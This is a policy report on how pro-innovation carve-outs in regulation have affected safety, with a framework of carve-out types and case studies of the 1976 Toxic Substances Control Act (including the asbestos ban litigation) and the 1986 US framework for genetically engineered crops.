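# How pro-innovation carve-outs in technology regulation have affected safety

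## What a pro-innovation carve-out is and how its effect on safety can be judged

In 1976 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to control toxic chemicals without unduly impeding innovation. Over the next four decades, the agency restricted only a handful of the tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving drugs for life-threatening diseases based on early signs of benefit, and people with HIV got effective medicines sooner than full trials would have allowed.

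Both rules contain a pro-innovation carve-out, a written provision that withholds, relaxes or delays a safety requirement to avoid slowing innovation or growth. Safety here includes the protection of people's savings as well as their health and the environment. The term applies only where lawmakers or regulators considered a protection and chose, in writing, to hold some of it back. Most new products need no carve-out, because in most of the economy anyone may sell a new product without asking permission. Carve-outs take six main forms.

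| Form | What lawmakers or regulators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clause | Direct a regulator to avoid burdening innovation when it uses its powers | Toxic chemicals, 1976 |
| Exemption | Place a product, firm or activity outside a rule | Derivatives traded privately between institutions, 2000 |
| Liability shield (safe harbor) | Protect a firm from lawsuits, outright or if it meets set conditions | Internet platforms, 1996 and 1998 |
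| Conditional early access | Permit sale now on partial evidence, in return for fuller evidence later | Drugs for serious diseases, 1992 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Let selected firms test products on real customers, under supervision and with relaxed or tailored rules | Financial technology, 2016 |
| Preemption | Override the laws of a lower level of government | State gambling laws, which the derivatives statute of 2000 displaced |

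One statute can combine several of these. Exemptions often grandfather products already on the market, letting them continue without meeting a new requirement. Preemption is the easiest to overlook, since it can lower protection while appearing to add some. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote after the state's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, gives cigarettes as an example. The federal government required a one-line warning on each pack from 1966, and weaker federal rules then displaced state efforts.

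### Two ways to be wrong

Regulators can err by blocking or delaying a good new product or by allowing a harmful one. *Between Permission and Protection*, by the legal scholars Larouche and Yu (2025), calls these Type I and Type II errors, respectively, and sorts legal regimes by which error their designers worked harder to avoid. Medicines and commercial aircraft fall under a "protective" approach, in which the firm must show before sale that its product meets set criteria. The digital economy developed under a "permissive" approach, in which firms release products first and authorities step in if harm appears.

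Under either approach, somebody has to find out whether the product is any good. Pre-sale trials put that burden on the firm, while free release puts much of it on the customers who get hurt. A carve-out moves a product some distance from the protective approach towards the permissive one, so it also shifts some of the burden from the firm to customers.

Delaying new products can also cause harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that American drug regulation could raise deaths and illness because approval was slow and expensive, an effect that came to be called the "drug lag". As a hypothetical example, suppose ten new drugs each need a three-year trial to find out whether they work. Eight would save 100 lives a year each, and the other two would kill 100 people a year each. If the regulator allows sale during the trials, the good drugs save 8 × 100 × 3 = 2,400 people and the bad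 ones kill 2 × 100 × 3 = 600. Requiring the trials first would therefore result in 1,800 more deaths overall.

If only three of the ten work, early sale saves 900 people and kills 2,100, so waiting would save a net 1,200 lives.

The odds are not the only thing that can reverse the answer. Go back to eight good drugs in ten, but suppose that after the trials expose the two bad ones it takes another twelve years to get them off the market. They now sell for fifteen years and kill 3,000, which is more than early sale saved. In general, if *p* is the chance that a drug works, *b* the lives a good one saves each year, *h* the lives a bad one takes, *T* the length of the trial and *L* the lag between bad news and withdrawal, the expected gain from early sale is

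*p* × *b* × *T* − (1 − *p*) × *h* × (*T* + *L*).

If eight in ten drugs are good, the gain disappears once *L* reaches nine years. The calculation also assumes that somebody finishes the trials, and if nobody does, *L* has no limit.

### The argument for restraint

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave one side of the dispute its slogan in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that the law should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless those who want a restriction can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

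The best reason for this default is that the harm a product does is easier to see than the benefits lost when a useful product is never built. Victims can complain, sue and appear on the news, while people who would have gained from the missing product never learn what they missed. A regulator who answers only for visible harms will therefore tend to be too strict. Thierer's example is the internet. Its operators prohibited commercial use until 1989, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over its predecessor network was illegal. The people who made that rule meant well, and no one could have measured the benefits it prevented until the network opened to business in the early 1990s.

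Regulators can also learn things from a product's use that no trial can show. Larouche and Yu, who do not share Thierer's conclusions, acknowledge that an authority ruling before sale has no real-world data on how people will use a product and depends on the applicant for most of its information.

Early rules can even make a technology more dangerous. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s, engineers were working on dozens of reactor types with very different safety profiles. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the world ended up with light water reactors, which experts at the time did not consider the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

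All of this depends on something else restraining the firm. Thierer (2023), applying his argument to AI in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, relied on product recalls, consumer protection law, the courts and firms' concern for their reputations. These are backstops, the things that still restrain a firm after a rule is relaxed. Bryan and Teodoridis likewise prefer liability after the fact to bans beforehand in most cases, and they warn that firms that gain from a breakthrough without answering for its harms will race to market regardless of safety. The case for dropping a pre-sale requirement therefore doesn't support a liability shield, which removes one of the backstops the case depends on.

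### The argument for precaution

Thierer defines the precautionary principle as the belief that the law should curtail innovations until their developers can prove they will do no harm. Its defenders usually ask only for action on a credible early warning, before proof of harm is complete, and their strongest argument is about timing.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in a 1980 book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that a society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so, and that by the time the harm is plain, control has become slow and expensive. Parson explains why in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms arrive late and are spread thinly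 over everyone. By then, firms, workers and customers have built their plans around the product and will fight to keep it. "Wait and see" therefore assumes that it will still be possible to act once the harm is visible, which means assuming that *L* is small.

Taken literally, the dilemma supports Thierer as much as his opponents, because half of it is the claim that early regulators know too little to regulate well. Genus and Stirling stress Collingridge's practical advice, which was to keep decisions easy to reverse, avoid dependence on any single technology and prefer many small installations to a few huge ones. He did not conclude that regulators should ban technologies.

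The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Parson tested it against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that control often did catch up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before their emissions were cleaned up, but the pollutants were familiar and regulators knew what to measure. Aviation and civilian nuclear power stayed safe because a few competent operators built redundancy into their equipment and routines. Control lagged most where a product caused harm in a new way, where the risk depended on how people and politics responded to it, and where the technology was diffuse and hard to define. Parson adds that even the successes count only if the environment can recover from the harm done during the delay.

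In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner used later science to check 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. Only four were false alarms: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real. In another third, the evidence was still inconclusive, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

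This finding helps correct a common complaint, but it doesn't fully support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case only if regulators had acted and later research showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Their count therefore leaves out the losses that worry Thierer and Peltzman most, which come from rules against real but trivial risks and from products that firms abandoned because approval would have cost too much.

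### Why the effect is hard to measure

Judging a carve-out's effect on safety requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. An industry that wins a carve-out often grows, and accidents increase with it. A stricter rule might have prevented those accidents, moved them to another country, or ended the industry along with its benefits.

Harm takes time to appear and longer to be recognized. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, but the US Surgeon General didn't officially recognize the link until 1964, and the tobacco companies didn't settle with the states until 1998. Anyone assessing cigarette policy in 1960 would have seen a thriving industry, but neither the official finding nor the settlement.

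The third difficulty, which is peculiar to carve-outs, is that relaxing a rule often removes the data that would show whether relaxing it was a mistake. If firms need not test a product, there are no test results, and if they need not register it, no one knows who was exposed to it. Shielding firms from lawsuits also cuts off evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts how litigation revealed what tobacco companies had known for decades. Voluntary reporting seldom fills the gap. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, written by Michael Frank for the think tank CSIS, cites a US government scheme for sharing data on cyber threats, which many firms joined but few gave anything useful. Airlines did much better by sending incident reports to an independent body that passed them on without names.

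Even good monitoring leaves large gaps in the data on harm. Drug companies and regulators in the European Union must monitor side effects continuously, yet the usual figure for deaths from adverse drug reactions there, about 197,000 a year, is a 25-year-old estimate extrapolated from American data, as Larouche and Yu point out. In lightly regulated fields, an absence of recorded harm may reflect only a lack of monitoring.

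The simplest of three useful comparisons is between the years before a rule and the years after, but it can easily mislead. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, follows the American steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871. Lindsey thinks the 1852 law made the industry safer, but a count of deaths would suggest it failed, because the deadliest wreck, the *Sultana*, killed about 1,700 people in 1865. The *Sultana* was breaking the law by sailing grossly overloaded on a badly patched boiler. A fairer comparison would use deaths per passenger instead of total deaths and consider whether anyone was enforcing the rule.

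Another method is to compare the same product in jurisdictions with different laws. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, while its European and Japanese counterparts did not. But countries differ in many ways besides the rule being studied, and warnings from one reach the others. The third method compares firms that a regulator admitted to a scheme with applicants it rejected. Because regulators try to choose the better firms, some of any difference between the groups will come from that selection.

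### Five questions and seven cases

Since no single number will do, the cases that follow face the same five questions.

1. Which protection did the carve-out relax? Dropping a test before sale and barring lawsuits after it expose people to different dangers.
2. Who had to prove what? A regulator that must prove harm before it can demand data may never get started.
3. Who measured harm? The seller, the regulator, an outside researcher and nobody at all are all answers that occur in practice.
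4. What backstop remained, and did anyone use it?
5. How long did correction take, counting from the first credible warning to a remedy that worked? For steamboats, from the first federal law to a central inspection service, it took 33 years.

The lessons that writers on AI have drawn from the history of regulation have depended a good deal on which cases they chose. The California report used the early internet, tobacco and the oil industry, and recommended transparency, outside verification and early action, with the caveat that it was not attributing the motives of tobacco firms to AI companies. Lindsey chose rules that failed or backfired, including Britain's Red Flag laws against early motor vehicles, and concluded that regulators need technical expertise, central oversight and room to adapt. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared four technologies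 for the research institute RAND and matched each to a kind of AI. For example, Vermeer matched the nuclear model to systems that are dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, and the internet model to systems that pose little risk. This approach is sensible, but it requires knowing how dangerous the AI is, and the two sides disagree about that.

People can draw opposite lessons from the same event. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars see the plan's collapse as a warning but are also encouraged that governments took such a radical idea seriously.

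The seven cases in this report are industrial chemicals, genetically engineered crops, fast-tracked drugs, internet platforms, derivatives, financial sandboxes and self-driving cars. Each is included because a legislature or an agency stated in writing that it would hold back regulation for the sake of innovation or growth. The cases were chosen regardless of outcome, and some of the results are good. By contrast, Hansen and Tickner report that the first volume of the European agency's series contained only missed warnings, because the editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they could use.

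Seven cases chosen by their written text cannot show how often carve-outs go wrong. They leave out regulators who hold back without putting it in writing, which may be the more common kind of restraint. Most are American, and all are well known. Provisions tend to become well known because an industry boomed under them or because something went badly wrong, so carve-outs that made no difference are missing. There is also no matching set of strict rules to compare the cases with, so any estimate of what would have been lost under strict rules has to come from evidence within each case.

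## Industrial chemicals: the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

The oldest of the seven carve-outs looks like the mildest. The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), or TSCA, gave the EPA authority over industrial chemicals and left pesticides, drugs, food, cosmetics and tobacco to other laws. In the Act's opening section, Congress directed the agency to use this authority so as "not to impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". In the same sentence, Congress said the Act's primary purpose was to ensure that innovation and commerce in chemicals "do not present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment".

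The full clause puts safety first, and another policy in the same list makes manufacturers responsible for developing data on the effects of their chemicals. An EPA administrator could have read these policies as a mandate for strict control, but the later sections, which set out the agency's powers, made that very hard to achieve.

### Old chemicals, new chemicals and the burden of proof

Congress treated a chemical as new if it was not on an inventory that the EPA was to compile. The first inventory listed about 62,000 substances, and firms could keep making and selling them without running safety tests. Congress grandfathered these chemicals because laboratories could not have tested them all at once and factories across the economy depended on them. But it set no deadline for working through the list. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, a legal history based on internal EPA records,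 notes that the vast majority of chemicals in use today, including asbestos, were already on the market in 1976.

A firm with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production. It had to submit any safety data it held, but Congress did not specify a minimum set of tests, so a firm that had done no testing could file a notice without test data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA scientists estimated the hazards largely by comparing each chemical with similar ones they knew more about. If the agency took no action before the review period ended, production could begin.

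The EPA could order firms to test a chemical only after making formal findings. Under one route, it had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient to judge the effects, and that testing was necessary. The agency therefore needed some evidence of a risk before it could order tests to investigate it. A second route required no evidence of hazard, but it applied only to chemicals that firms made in substantial quantities and that reached people or the environment in substantial amounts, and the agency often lacked exposure data too. Both routes required a full rulemaking for each order, with oral hearings and a transcript. By 2005, according to the GAO, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals.

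Restricting an existing chemical was even harder. The EPA had to find an unreasonable risk, weigh the health effects against the economic consequences, and choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. Courts could uphold a restriction only if "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than the one for most federal rules.

In the four decades before 2016, the EPA used its powers to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. The Act itself required one of these restrictions, on the industrial coolants known as PCBs. The others covered chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, dioxin in certain wastes, hexavalent chromium in some cooling systems, and asbestos. The asbestos rule mostly failed, which was a major reason the agency restricted so few chemicals.

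### The asbestos ban of 1989

The EPA chose asbestos as a test case because the evidence against it was strong. Signs of a higher cancer risk among American asbestos workers had appeared in the 1930s, and by the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that the fibers caused lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) and asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs). The agency announced its plans in 1979 and ten years later issued the final rule, which banned almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996.

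Rothschild's archival work shows that much of those ten years went to a fight inside the government, though the usual account treats them as a period of careful analysis. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations, blocked the ban and pressed the EPA to leave asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. The budget office relented only after a congressional investigation.

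Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out almost the whole ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The opinion cites the agency's own estimate that the rule would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The judges then reviewed the ban product by product.

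| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The judges remarked that Americans could expect more than a dozen deaths from swallowed toothpicks over the same thirteen years, more than twice the number that the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

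The table leaves out brakes and other friction products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a much lower cost per life. The EPA's totals imply an average cost of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life for the whole ban, which falls within the range of $400,000 to $7 million that the agency's guidelines at the time assigned to a life. But that average doesn't justify the ban on pipe, because the EPA could have banned brakes without banning pipe.

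The court also faulted the EPA's analysis. The agency had compared a world with no further regulation to a world with no asbestos, without working out what labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. It had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and listed any saved later as an "unquantified" benefit. For some products, it relied on exposure estimates adopted after the public hearings had closed. Without them, the estimated number of lives saved by the ban on gaskets fell from 32 to about 7.

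The EPA had also declined to weigh the dangers of the substitutes. Vinyl chloride, used to make the plastic pipe that would replace asbestos cement, causes cancer, and a study the EPA had commissioned left open whether replacement brakes would stop older cars safely. The judges wrote that they might otherwise have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes. Rothschild thinks they believed the industry too readily on this point, since the EPA had found the evidence against the substitutes weak and European cars already used asbestos-free brakes.

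### What sank the ban

The judges decided the case without citing the innovation clause. They did cite a separate provision that required the EPA to consider a rule's effects on the economy, including on "technological innovation". But when they discussed innovation directly, they agreed with the agency that a ban can encourage it.

Unlike the innovation clause, the phrase "least burdensome" was part of the legal test that a court had to apply, and it mattered far more. The judges read the Act's list of possible restrictions as a ladder, with warning labels near the bottom and a total ban at the top. They expected the EPA to start with the mildest option and weigh the costs and benefits of each. At one point they wrote that a ban would fail if any other rule could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Taken literally, this is close to impossible to satisfy, because an opponent can always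 propose one more alternative. The phrase was itself a carve-out, as its Senate sponsor had said he did not want the EPA imposing one control where another would work with less burden on industry.

For years, many EPA officials and environmental groups concluded that no regulation could pass this test. Rothschild argues that the agency's analysis was the bigger problem. Staff in the EPA's toxics office objected on principle to putting a price on human life, so they gave the lives saved no monetary value. They also left out deaths from asbestosis and several cancers, as well as deaths among maintenance workers and the general population.

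Rothschild redid the calculation using the information the EPA had in 1984, when it expected the ban to prevent 2,279 deaths. Adding the other diseases raises this by 10 to 20 percent. The agency's data also implied a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the 70 percent of 250 million Americans who lived in cities, which adds 1,750 deaths and brings the total to about 4,400. Rothschild values each life at $3.7 million, assumes that the benefits begin after fifteen years because asbestos diseases develop slowly, and discounts them at 3 percent a year. The benefits then approach $7.5 billion, against costs of $5.8 billion. At the 10 percent rate the budget office wanted, the benefits shrink to $1.4 billion and the costs to $1.9 billion, so the ban narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

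The case for the ban weakened while the budget office held it up. OSHA tightened its workplace limits and manufacturers abandoned several asbestos products, so a ban would save fewer lives. By 1989 the EPA's estimate of lives saved had fallen from 2,279 to 202. Valuing those 202 lives gives about $330 million, less than the ban's $450 million cost, so the benefits exceed the cost only if the agency also counts deaths in other groups. Rothschild's largest estimate of the benefits for the mid-1980s, more than $20 billion, relies on a National Academy of Sciences figure for the risk to city dwellers, which the Academy had warned against treating as definitive. Some of the risk also came from asbestos already in buildings, which a ban on new products would not have removed. Rothschild makes a good case that the EPA could have justified its ban in 1984, but a weaker one for 1989.

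Rothschild is more convincing about what happened after the ruling. The judges had sent the rule back to the EPA for more work, and E. Donald Elliott, then the agency's general counsel, believed they mainly wanted "some evidence that the Agency had considered less drastic means". A former head of the toxics office also thought the agency could redo the rule. But after the court refused a rehearing, the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the EPA turned to voluntary agreements with manufacturers. Career staff were demoralized, and officials later told the GAO they would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban under this part of the law.

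The statute set a heavy burden, and the agency lost in court because its poor analysis did not meet it. The agency then decided not to try again, so it banned no existing chemical for 25 years.

### How much harm the law allowed

Rothschild puts US asbestos deaths at more than 40,000 a year, but TSCA is not to blame for most of them. Asbestos diseases usually appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so many of the people dying in the 1990s and 2000s had breathed the fibers before the EPA proposed its ban. Asbestos consumption was also falling fast, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 100,000 by the late 1980s, according to the US Geological Survey. Even Rothschild's 4,400 deaths come to only about 150 a year when spread over 30 years.

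Much of the protection against asbestos came from outside the EPA. OSHA cut the legal limit on fibers in workplace air from 12 per cubic centimeter in 1971 to 0.2 by the time of the ruling. Lawsuits were at least as important. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the latest litigation, traces the modern era of asbestos claims to a 1973 decision in favor of an insulation worker. By the mid-1980s, workers were filing thousands of claims a year, and a company that kept selling asbestos risked bankruptcy regardless of what the EPA did.

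Asbestos is a poor guide to the damage done by TSCA as a whole. Its dangers were well known, and its victims had a recognizable disease and could find lawyers. Few other grandfathered chemicals shared any of these features. If one of them slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, nobody would have had the test results needed to notice, and the victims would have had no reason to suspect the chemical. The total harm from grandfathering could therefore be small or very large.

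Grandfathering can also protect a use that regulators learn about decades after it began. *What's New?*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes a dispute over Inhance, which treats plastic containers with fluorine. The process creates certain PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. In 2015 and 2021 the EPA invited comment on a proposed rule covering new uses of these substances, and Inhance did not report that it was already making them. The EPA later ordered it to stop, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers over new uses because this use was not new.

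### The 2016 reform

Congress amended TSCA in 2016, after the chemical industry began to want a stronger federal law. By the 2010s, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Companies found it impractical to make different products for different states, so the strictest law often set the national standard. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products.

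The industry gained preemption, so states may no longer restrict a chemical once the EPA has evaluated it and found no unreasonable risk. Congress kept the innovation clause but, in return for preemption, removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred the EPA from considering cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency still considers cost when choosing a remedy. It must now evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. It can order tests without first gathering evidence of harm, and it must decide on each new chemical before production begins.

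Rothschild thinks this trade-off is bad for safety. An agency that wants to avoid regulating a chemical can still define its risks narrowly, and doing so now also restricts the states' power to regulate the chemical. The first Trump administration left exposures covered by other laws out of its evaluations of several chemicals, which made it easier to find no unreasonable risk. The European Union, by contrast, requires companies to produce the safety information themselves.

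The chemical industry complains mainly about the EPA's reviews of new chemicals. A 2023 GAO audit found that the agency had met its 90-day deadline in fewer than 10 percent of reviews since 2017. Trade groups argue that companies respond by launching new products abroad or by continuing to use older chemicals that may be more dangerous. The argument about older chemicals makes sense, because a grandfathered product can stay on sale while its replacement waits for approval, but it lacks a count of how many delayed chemicals were safer than the ones they would have replaced. Some of the delay came from giving the agency much more work without enough staff to do it, which Congress could fix without weakening the review.

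### Courts, delays and proposals since 2024

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, 45 years after it first announced plans to act. More than 70 countries had already banned asbestos. The EPA gave some chlorine plants that use asbestos filters up to twelve years to convert. In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the ban, a review that could have taken about 30 months, but it dropped the plan the following month.

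Chemical companies continued to argue in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because no party had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that would entitle it to sue. The ban therefore survived in the court that had rejected the previous one, but the judges did not rule on the EPA's reasoning. The rule does not address the asbestos already in older buildings.

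Another 2024 rule, on methylene chloride, did worse. The chemical is a solvent used in paint strippers, and its fumes can kill. The rule prohibited 40 of its 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) described the court challenge to the rule as the first to the kind of restriction that the 2016 amendments require. Before the hearing, the EPA weakened its own position by telling the court that it would no longer defend two of the policies behind the rule (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*).

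On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk on which it depended. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), a summary from a law firm that specializes in chemicals, reports that the judges found the risk assessment arbitrary, unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the best available science. This supports Rothschild's reading of the asbestos case, because the EPA lost over its analysis even though Congress had removed the "least burdensome" requirement ten years earlier. The ruling also shows that removing the requirement left a demanding standard of evidence in place.

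The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has pushed the EPA the other way. In May 2026 it sent a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE back to the agency, which had not dealt properly with exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026) explains that the rule stays in force while the agency reconsiders it.

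The EPA has also been easing its own requirements. In July 2026 it postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals to give companies more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment (Borst, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, 2026). It has proposed to stop judging each chemical as a whole. The draft would let the agency leave out particular uses, and exposures it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026). That could produce more findings of no unreasonable risk, each of which can block state restrictions.

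The EPA is still working through its backlog under the reformed law. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the agency had to issue final restrictions on three chemicals and propose restrictions on fourteen.

Congress may rewrite the law again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) wrote that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees that help fund the program but probably would not make larger changes to the law.

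## Genetically engineered crops: the US biotechnology framework of 1986

Ten years after TSCA, the Reagan administration had to decide how to regulate plants and microbes whose DNA scientists had altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Companies were preparing to release these organisms outdoors, and no federal law dealt with them specifically. The industry worried more about how many older laws might apply than about a gap in the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies ‘flash a thumbs-up’ on US guidelines*. A White House working group began studying the problem in 1984, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* in the Federal Register in 1986.

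The working group wrote that it had sought a balance between "regulation adequate to ensure health and environmental safety" and enough flexibility "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". Like the TSCA policy clause, this clause puts safety and innovation in a single sentence, but it has less legal force because it appears in a policy notice that Congress never voted on. Its main effect was the accompanying decision not to ask for a new law.

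The group argued that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new legislation and would give companies more certainty, and that engineered products were too varied for one statute to cover. It did add requirements for some microbes, and it applied TSCA's notice requirement for new chemicals to those that combined genes from unrelated organisms. It also promised that companies would have to demonstrate a product's safety to an agency before selling it.

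### Three agencies and a plant-pest law

The framework divided oversight of crops among three agencies. The EPA regulates plants that make their own pesticide. The FDA oversees food and animal feed. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) guards against plant pests, organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them.

The USDA's powers came from old quarantine laws, so it needed a reason to treat an engineered crop as a possible pest. Under its 1987 rules, field trials of an engineered plant usually require a permit or a simpler notification if the plant contains genetic material from a plant pest or if a plant pest was used to insert the material. The developer can later petition for "nonregulated status". If the department finds that the crop is not a plant pest, it must grant the petition and then has no authority to keep regulating the crop, according to the Congressional Research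 Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

The FDA asked for less, deciding in 1992 that food from engineered crops should generally meet the same legal standard as other food, with the producer responsible for its safety. It invited developers to consult the agency before selling a new variety. In 2001 it proposed making advance notice mandatory but never did so, and in 2024 it reaffirmed the voluntary system. Developers have generally consulted anyway, probably because few grain buyers would want a crop whose developer had not. Still, voluntary consultation falls short of the demonstration of safety promised in the 1986 framework.

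American officials say this system regulates the product, not the process, meaning that a crop's characteristics should determine how much scrutiny it gets, regardless of how it was made. In practice, whether the USDA reviews a crop depends heavily on the process. Many early engineered crops contained DNA from a bacterium that infects plants, which brought them under the USDA's rules. In 2011 the department decided that a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside those rules because its developer had used no plant-pest material and had inserted the genes with a device that shoots DNA into cells. The same trait in the same grass could therefore have faced a full review or none, depending on how the developer made it.

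### The evidence on health

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the most thorough review of the crops' safety, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. Their committee of 20 heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 comments and documents.

In a typical feeding study, researchers gave one group of rodents engineered food and another group ordinary food. The groups were often too small to reveal a modest difference, and the committee found fault with the design of many of the studies. It still concluded that the large body of experiments gave enough evidence that the food did not harm animals. Livestock health records from before and after farmers switched to engineered feed also showed no ill effects. They cover far more animals than any laboratory could keep, but farmers slaughter most livestock young, so the records reveal little about diseases that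 take years to develop.

To look for effects on human health, the committee compared disease rates in North America and Europe. Americans and Canadians had been eating engineered food since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe ate much less of it. If the food caused a common disease, rates should have risen more in North America than in Europe. The committee found no such pattern for cancer, obesity, type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, celiac disease, autism or food allergies. US cancer figures from 1975 to 2011 showed no obvious change in trend after 1996, when the main engineered crops arrived. Celiac disease had begun rising in the United States before then, and it rose similarly in Britain.

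This comparison can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Diets, medical testing and survey methods also changed on both sides of the Atlantic, and those changes could easily hide a 1 percent increase in a common disease. Fifteen years is a short time in which to detect a slow-growing cancer. The committee acknowledged these problems and had no long-term studies comparing people who ate the food with people who did not. Such studies would have been very difficult to run in the United States, where sellers did not have to label engineered food until 2022.

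Allergies are the clearest example of missing data. No animal test can predict whether a new protein will cause a food allergy, so developers check whether it resembles a known allergen and whether simulated stomach fluid breaks it down. In 2004, an earlier National Academies panel recommended also testing for allergies after sale. The 2016 committee found that no one had taken steps to do this and acknowledged that such testing would be difficult.

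The committee concluded that, as far as anyone had been able to detect, the engineered foods on the market posed no higher risk to health than their conventional counterparts. The safety of the herbicides sprayed on the crops is less settled. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the main one, as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015, but European and Canadian regulators disagreed. Bayer, which bought glyphosate's main producer, Monsanto, agreed in 2020 to pay about $10 billion to settle claims that the herbicide had caused cancer, without admitting fault.

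Later evidence has not overturned the committee's findings on food. Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) pooled 21 years of field data on maize and found that grain from engineered varieties contained about 29 percent less mold toxin. If that reduction reaches consumers, it is a small health benefit.

### StarLink, rice and drifting herbicide

The best-known failure of the system involved StarLink, a maize that produced an insect-killing protein called Cry9C. The protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, as many food allergens do, so in 1998 the EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. This restriction depended on farmers and grain handlers keeping StarLink separate from other maize, in a supply chain that mixes grain from many farms. In September 2000, a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food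 companies recalled about 300 products, and the developer, Aventis, gave up its license.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 28 people who had reported reactions that looked like allergies and tested the blood of 17. It found no sign of an allergy to Cry9C, though the EPA's scientific advisers did not think the test could rule one out.

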